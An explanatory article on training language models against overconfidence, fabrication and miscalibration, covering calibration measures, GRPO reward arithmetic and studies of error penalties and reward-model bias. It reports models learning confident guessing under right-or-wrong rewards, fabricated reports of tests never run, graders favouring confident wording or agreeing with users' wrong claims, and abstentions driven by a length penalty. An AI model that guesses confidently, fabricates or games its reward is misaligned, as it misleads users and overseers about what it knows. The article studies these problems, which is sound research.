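# Penalising overconfidence, fabrication and miscalibration in the training of language models

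## What overconfidence, fabrication and calibration mean in training

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. Nothing in this process checks whether the text is true, so chatbots produce false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations. Developers can try to catch them afterwards, using a search engine or a second program to check the output. They can also try to prevent them in training by changing which outputs score well. The difficulty is deciding how to score an answer that is false or sounds surer than it should.

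Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" from ChatGPT, a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange from Claude, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy" from DeepSeek. All three were wrong, and no chatbot replied that it did not know.

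### Four faults

Several faults overlap in those replies. They are easier to see apart in answers to a simple question: what is the capital of Australia? (It is Canberra.)

- A wrong answer is false, and that is all. "Possibly Sydney, but I'm not certain" is wrong, though it warns the reader.
- An overconfident answer states or implies more certainty than the model's accuracy supports. "Definitely Sydney" is one. So is "definitely Canberra", if it comes from a model that gets only half of such questions right.
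- A fabrication presents invented content as real: "Sydney, under the Federal Seat Act of 1931", where the Act is made up. A report of having run a test that never ran belongs here too.
- A miscalibrated confidence report is a number that does not fit the record. A model writes "90% sure" after each of a hundred capitals and gets sixty right. No single answer reveals this fault, because it belongs to the whole set.

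Research papers often treat these as the same thing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. This matters for reading results because, in papers on question answering, a "hallucination rate" is usually the share of wrong answers, hedged or not. A training method that taught a model to put "I'm not sure, but" in front of every mistake would leave that rate unchanged, although readers would be better off.

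Fabrication is also harder to check than other factual errors. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for programs that detect hallucinations, separates text that contradicts established knowledge from text that introduces something nobody can verify, such as an invented person or concept. A checker can look up the capital of Australia, but it can only fail to find an invented court case, which is weaker evidence of an error.

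Kim and colleagues add a test of whether the model could have answered correctly. They paraphrase the question, without adding hints, and check whether any version produces the right answer. If one does, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". About ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels, but trying more can still produce a right answer, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit on missing knowledge. The distinction is useful for training because discouraging a wrong answer may be enough when the model can already produce the right one, but it cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

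### Where confidence can be read

Let p be the true probability that an answer is correct, and q the confidence the model states. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from how often similar answers are correct. They can read the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer, from a number it writes when prompted for one, or from its wording, which can range from "possibly" to "definitely".

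Measures of a model's confidence often disagree because they track different things. A token probability is how likely a string of text is to come next, not how likely the claim is to be true. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" make the same claim, yet they compete for probability. The probability also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. For the same answers, the first score made the models look mostly underconfident and the second made them look overconfident.

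Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, add a further distortion. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model has typically settled on an answer during the working. When it then writes the answer, it gives those tokens probabilities close to 1, whatever the value of p.

A stated number avoids that problem but has another. Training shapes it as it shapes any other text the model produces, so it need not reflect an internal measure of confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

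Wording is the signal of confidence that most readers see, and the hardest to score, because words like "probably" have to be converted into numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its conversion from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. Averaging people's interpretations hides how much they disagree. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that readers differ substantially over the same hedge, and finds that most models hedge poorly by default.

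A developer can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With two samples, the average of agreement and the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone did with eight. So the two signals carry partly different information, and a training method that improves one does not necessarily improve the other.

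### Three measures

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct at that confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence (often ten bins), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

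The Brier score is the average of (q − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

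Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and six are correct. All ten fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30. The Brier score averages (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each correct answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one, which gives (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. The table compares this with other ways of labelling the same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
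|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six correct, 10% on the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 51% on the six correct, 49% on the four wrong | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1 |

The model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero because all its answers fall into one bin, and its average accuracy in that bin is also 60%. Yet these scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check. The model in the third row has a worse ECE but is far more useful. AUROC can mislead in the opposite direction. In the last row, the scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one but are nearly meaningless as probabilities.

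The Brier score depends on both properties. When q is the same for every answer and a is the accuracy, the score equals (q − a)² + a(1 − a). In the first row, that is 0.09 for miscalibration plus 0.24 that remains even when q equals a. The 0.24 can shrink only if the model tells right answers from wrong ones. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) objects that the Brier score mixes the two properties and so is not a pure measure of either. The mixture is attractive in a training target, and one of the main proposals relies on the Brier score because its expected value is best when q equals p.

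Damani and colleagues trained an open model with seven billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. The model reached 63% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get the same scores if it gave 100% confidence for every answer.

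### How feedback changes a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and updates raise the probability of the token that came next at each position. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A pretrained model's token probabilities may still be roughly calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues cite both theory and measurements that support this.

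The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with target answers and use the same arithmetic to raise the probability of each token in the target. The model learns to imitate whatever the targets contain, including their tone, so if every target is a confident answer, it learns to produce confident answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and each one gets a single number called a reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check against a known answer. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The simplest version, a right-or-wrong reward, is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

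"Well-rewarded" needs a point of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that many of the experiments on calibration use, takes it from the model's other attempts. The model answers one prompt several times, and each response gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

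Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, two of which are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for a wrong one. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update, because GRPO can only learn from differences in reward among responses the model already produces.

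Reinforcement learning can also push a model a long way from where it started, sometimes towards odd text that happens to score well. Many developers therefore add an anchor. Instead of the average reward alone, they maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over responses the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, which should preserve both good and bad calibration. Damani and colleagues left out the KL term.

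### Punitive and corrective feedback

Punitive feedback makes an output less likely without showing what should replace it. Corrective feedback supplies a better output or points towards one. Both are technical terms for changes to probabilities and don't imply that a model experiences anything.

Because probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) compares two models answering a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C. Both give C 40%. The first gives 31% to A, 27% to B and 1% to "I don't know". The second gives 15% to A, 5% to B and 39% to "I don't know". If a penalty reduced A to zero and its probability were shared among the other options in proportion to what they already had, the first model would give about 58% to C and 39% to B,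 which is also wrong, and would still almost never decline to answer. The second would give about 47% to C and 46% to "I don't know". Real updates are messier, because changing a model's parameters for one question also alters its answers to others. But the same penalty can lead to a different mistake in one model and an abstention (declining to answer) in another.

Most training methods mix corrective and punitive feedback, though fine-tuning on a supplied answer is entirely corrective. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to weighted supervised learning on responses labelled positive and negative. Training on the negative responses is punitive, while training on the positive ones moves the model towards better answers, but only ones it has already produced. The presence of negative updates doesn't settle how a method will behave. Lambert reports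 an experiment on why reinforcement learning erases less of a model's earlier abilities than fine-tuning does. Training on the model's own outputs accounted for the difference, and the negative updates had no discernible effect. However, the experiment measured forgetting, and the results may well differ for honesty about uncertainty.

Researchers have proposed five main ways to use these tools against overconfidence and fabrication. One is to subtract a penalty λ for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, so that answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds some threshold t. Another is to have the model state q and to score q against the outcome. Because long answers mix true and false sentences, some researchers check each claim separately instead of judging the answer as a whole. Others train the model on a corrected version of its answer.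 The last proposal is to reward a model for admitting that it made something up.

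## How ordinary rewards train confident guessing

Most of the five proposals agree that pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, which the model fills with plausible falsehoods, and that the rewards and tests developers use afterwards favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, and their argument about pretraining holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

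### False answers from true text

The argument links writing to a true-or-false exam. Half the exam consists of valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half of plausible false texts chosen at random. A language model can sit this exam without extra training, by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above some cutoff. Let V be the number of valid texts and E the number of plausible false ones. With the cutoff at 1/E, Kalai and colleagues prove that

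rate of false output ≥ 2 × exam error rate − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cutoff and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from how the exam mixes its items. Each false text makes up 1/(2E) of the exam. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above the cutoff of 1/E, so it writes the text more than twice as often as the exam contains it. Valid texts that the model rejects also lead to errors, though less directly. A calibrated model gives texts below the cutoff about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most V/E of that probability, so the rest falls on false texts.

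The birthday of someone who never appears in the training data has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true items, which make up half the exam, so its exam error rate is 0.5. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model guessing uniformly would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

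Pretraining should keep δ small. If the model gave its high-probability texts too much or too little total weight, scaling their probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But later training can make δ large. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a false birthday, but it writes that phrase far more often than the training text does, so δ approaches 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Because δ compares a model's output with its training text and doesn't involve its stated confidence, q, a model with a large δ could still report confidence that perfectly matches how often it is right.

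Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete prediction for facts with no pattern behind them. The rate of false output should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their share can be used to estimate how many questions will concern people it never saw. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sample so far appears only once, about a fifth of the next questions will be about people who aren't in the sample.

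The 20% is approximate because the full bound, which holds with 99% probability, also subtracts δ, 2/E and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the bound is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

These proofs assume error-free training data and test prompts that come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The result on one-off facts also assumes that facts are random, independent of each other and expressible in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where several of these assumptions fail. More seriously, the bound does not account for some well-known fabrications. Books and articles tend to appear many times online, so few are one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

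The theorems also don't show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, co-author Vempala says that later training could in principle cut the hallucination rate to zero. The second half of the argument is therefore needed to explain why it hasn't.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even when a model guesses someone's birthday with a 1/365 chance of being correct.

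GRPO turns this difference into updates. Suppose a model responds to one question eight times, with five replies of "I don't know", two wrong guesses and one lucky correct guess. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses get −0.38 each, so the update makes "I don't know" less likely. Had the lucky guess been wrong, all eight rewards would have been zero and the update would not have discouraged guessing, because a wrong guess scores no lower than an abstention.

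Tests matter too, because developers use test scores to choose between models and methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench could favour guessing, because its ten-point scale puts unhelpful responses at 3 or 4 and fair responses with factual errors or hallucinations at 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

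| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The two models could differ in knowledge as well as in willingness to guess, so a second run by Kalai and colleagues is better evidence. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When it was also told that only correct answers would earn credit, abstentions fell to 1.5%, accuracy rose to 21.8% and errors rose to 76.7%. Abstentions fell by about 62 points, while right answers rose by only 6 and wrong ones by 56. The model had been declining questions that it would mostly have got wrong, but a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer that behaviour.

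The same incentive discourages fixes. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA from about 44% to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so scoring by accuracy alone would favour the model without the fix.

Those figures show what tests reward, while Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied what happens when a right-or-wrong reward trains a model directly. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

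Shi and colleagues then gave the models questions with no answer, such as a word problem with a necessary number missing. On one set of these, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards. Across four models and three such sets, nine of the twelve refusal rates after training were 2% or lower.

Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same Qwen model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set. At 50%, some models lost about ten points of accuracy on answerable questions.

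This is good evidence that the reward suppressed refusals that the larger models could easily produce, but weaker evidence that the repaired models could recognise the limits of their knowledge. The Qwen model's refusals also rose from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But the answerable test questions all came from mathematics and physics, so a model that had learnt to refuse anything outside those subjects would do just as well. Some of the training refusals were also mistaken. Another model had rewritten the problems to make them unanswerable, and two of the authors judged only 87% of a sample of the rewrites to be correct.

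Language models still answer flawed questions in 2026. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) collected 471 attempted answers to questions that left out what they referred to. Only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

### Graders that favour a confident tone

A right-or-wrong reward explains why models answer, but not why they sound sure. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that such a reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, q, so it neither favours nor penalises overconfidence. Yet in *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers. They hedged 11% of their right ones, so the difference was too small for hedging to be much use as a warning.

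A likely source of the confident tone is the grader. Most open-ended requests have no answer key, so the reward comes from a second model, called a reward model. It learns from pairs in which a person or another model has chosen the better response. Training minimises

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. If the people or models doing the choosing like confident text, R will tend to rise with confidence.

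*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by attaching random confidence scores, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10), to nearly 3,000 pairs of responses. Without any scores, the reward model ArmoRM gave the better response the higher reward in 92% of pairs. When the same response was shown with a high score and with a low one, ArmoRM favoured the high score for 97% of the better responses and 87% of the worse ones. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, ArmoRM picked the better response only 41% of the time. A second model, Tulu 2, had a much milder bias, favouring the higher score about 60% of the time.

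Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. PPO-M changes the reward model. It makes four versions of each training pair, by adding a high and a low confidence score to both the chosen and the rejected response. It then fine-tunes the reward model to score high confidence above low for chosen responses, and low above high for rejected ones. The loss is

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

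In one reward model, this cut the preference for high confidence on rejected responses from 94% to 38%. The model remained about as good at picking the better response when neither response stated a confidence level. Ordinary PPO then uses the repaired reward model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the confidence statement from a response, scores what is left (call this r), and compares r with a running average m of recent scores. The final reward is

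r + 2(r − m)(q − 0.5)

with q rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose m is 2. A response that scores 3 gets 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. A response that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% and 1.8 at 10%. So confidence helps above-average responses and hurts below-average ones.

The table gives the ECE (lower is better) for a Llama 3 8B model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the "confidence prompts" column, the model had to state its confidence on some training prompts, and the unrepaired reward model scored its responses.

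| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Science questions | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Common sense | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Counting objects | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Letting a biased reward model score stated confidence made calibration worse on four of the six tests. PPO-C was better calibrated than ordinary PPO on all six and PPO-M on five, with accuracy never more than about three points lower. But neither method reliably helped the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this ability, fell under both methods on the science, common sense and misconceptions tests. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lowering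 confidence overall.

The formulas suggest that this happens because both repairs reward high confidence in responses that a grader likes, which are not always correct. PPO-C's reward is also linear in q, so a model that expects to score above average does best by stating 100% confidence, whatever the value of p.

The bias has persisted despite these repairs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the hedge was on the correct answer.

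Their own fix requires no retraining. They compare a reward model's internal activations on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, average the difference to get a direction, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. After this, each reward model scored unhedged answers higher on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on those it got wrong. Results with explicit confidence labels were mixed. Removing the direction entirely raised one model's correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13.

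However, a biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of those five reward models, and the Llama model's stated confidence didn't change. Its confidence rose, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell, only when they added a penalty for long responses. This may be partly because hedges make responses longer. The result suggests that developers who remove one bias should check whether the others changed, and that reward-model tests alone can't show how much overconfidence training will cause.

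Human graders penalise hedges as well. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged when its own uncertainty was high. Correct turns received an average correctness rating of 59 out of 100 with a hedge and 82 without one, though only 13 correct turns were hedged, which is a small sample. Users can reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error, but using their ratings as rewards trains the model to stop hedging.

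Model judges, which increasingly replace human graders, have a similar weakness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that more assertive wording moved verdicts towards a candidate by 4 to 11 percentage points under ordinary prompting. The best prompting method it tested cut this to 2 points or less. Fake references can also sway both human and model judges, according to earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

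### Errors with the evidence in view

Incentives to guess can't be the whole explanation, because models also contradict information they have been given. A model summarising a document already has the facts it needs, so it gains nothing by guessing. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge assessed a database move and could inspect the system itself. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but its prompt contained a false warning from a supposed expert, and it failed the run with a score of 0.70. Without the warning, the score was 0.99. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) cites work in which models perceived an image correctly and then gave a verdict inconsistent with it.

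Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers more than missing facts. It applies whenever a model can't separate valid from invalid output, including when its design is wrong for the task. Their example is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Its only input is "out of" in both cases, so it makes the same prediction for both and is wrong at least half the time over the two sentences. The pronoun it needs is in the prompt, but too far back for the model to use. Modern models can read the whole prompt, though they may still use it badly.

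That doesn't explain the database judge, which read the evidence correctly and then overrode it, but a bias towards agreement might. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five reward models then scored the wrong answer above the right one in 24% to 63% of cases. Training against such a reward model could teach deference to a confident claim even when the evidence contradicts it. This incentive differs from the incentive to guess and is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues' repair couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Credit for "I don't know" would not help much, because the judge already had the answer, so a reward would have to compare its verdict with the evidence.

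## First view: penalise wrong answers and let the model decline

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" receive the same reward, a model loses no reward by guessing, but the user must either act on the guess or spend time checking it. The first proposal is to include this burden in the reward by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, with a larger λ where errors do more harm.

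Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) make a strong case for this view in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Checking a trivia answer takes almost no time, while checking a formal proof can take hours, so a reward that gives every wrong answer a score of zero ignores much of what users care about. They also want the model to decide whether to answer, rather than report its confidence and have a separate rule decide whether the user sees the answer. A model that only has to choose between answering and declining doesn't need to estimate p exactly. It only needs to get p on the right side of a threshold, which should be easier to learn. It can also decide partway through its working whether to keep trying.

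### Where the threshold comes from

A model that answers with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when p is above

t = λ/(1 + λ)

This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

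Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. With λ = 1, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. With λ = 3, answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above a threshold, which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.75 for λ = 3. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 0.9, and a penalty of 100 to 0.99. With no penalty, the reward is the same as the right-or-wrong reward, and the threshold is zero.

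Rewarding abstention can produce the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a reward of 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error leads to the same choices as a penalty of λ. In the example with λ = 3, answering would score 0.6 on average and abstaining 0.75. They prefer this version when describing the rules to a model because the incentive is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

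The formula describes what an ideal model would do given the value of p. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces a model that behaves this way.

### A penalty of one point

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest case, λ = 1, using GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same models with their version of the right-or-wrong reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

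The difference shows up in a group of just two responses, one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward both get −1, so the update favours neither. With λ = 1 the rewards are 0 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1. (Any penalty above zero would give the same two advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.)

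Abstaining doesn't always beat the group's average reward, though. Suppose a group of eight contains four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.25, so the abstentions fall below it and become less likely. If four answers are wrong and two are correct, the average is −0.25 and the abstentions become more likely. The direction depends on whether the model is right in more than half of the answers it attempts, which is the threshold for λ = 1. Training doesn't need p as an input, because the model's repeated attempts provide an estimate of it.

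Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Error penalty, λ = 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

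Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and errors by 20.1 points. It therefore produced the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which probably includes most users.

The penalty reduced correct answers more on other question sets. Averaged over CRAG and three others, the model trained with the penalty got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong. The results also depended on the retrieved documents. Without them, the right-or-wrong reward raised CRAG errors from 44.5% to 57.2%, while the penalty cut them to 16.3%.

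Wei and colleagues also picked out the CRAG questions that almost none of their methods could answer. The model trained with the penalty abstained on 84.5% of these, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. This is good evidence that the penalty teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer, though it is less informative about how many answerable questions the model also declines.

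They then kept the penalty at 1 and changed the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns r, a model should answer when p is above (1 + r)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Abstentions rose as expected, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they scored models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives abstentions zero. If abstentions earned half a point in the test, the model trained with that reward would score 51.6 and the model trained with zero would score 49.2. So the experiment shows that the reward can move the threshold, but not which threshold is best.

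The grader matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model with a simple rule, the trained model declined almost every question.

### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues varied λ in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their first experiment used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each islander always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. They trained separate copies of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven islanders. Every prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know".

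With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and solved about 84% of the puzzles. With penalties of 1, 2 and 10, the accuracy of the answers it gave rose to 95%, 97% and more than 99%. The model abstained more often on harder puzzles. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the logically complex ones and 10% of the simpler ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

The λ = 10 model nearly had the same outcome. Around step 80 of training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still declined more than 95% of the hard ones. The model had evidently kept its ability to solve easy puzzles, and it learned which puzzles to attempt.

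On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty wrote in its working that it was stuck, then gave a wrong answer. Over repeated attempts, it was right 41% of the time and wrong 48% of the time. The model trained with λ = 1 was wrong 8% of the time and abstained 70% of the time, but it was right only about half as often. This supports the idea that the model already had doubts, and that the reward without a penalty gave it no reason to abstain.

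However, some of these abstentions may have little to do with doubt about an answer. Of 44 that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long". They had prompted the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, and their reward penalised responses that ran over the limit. A model could do well by learning to abstain when its working got long. Length is a useful sign of difficulty in logic puzzles but might not be for factual questions.

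The second experiment used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each figure in the table is an average over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
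| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

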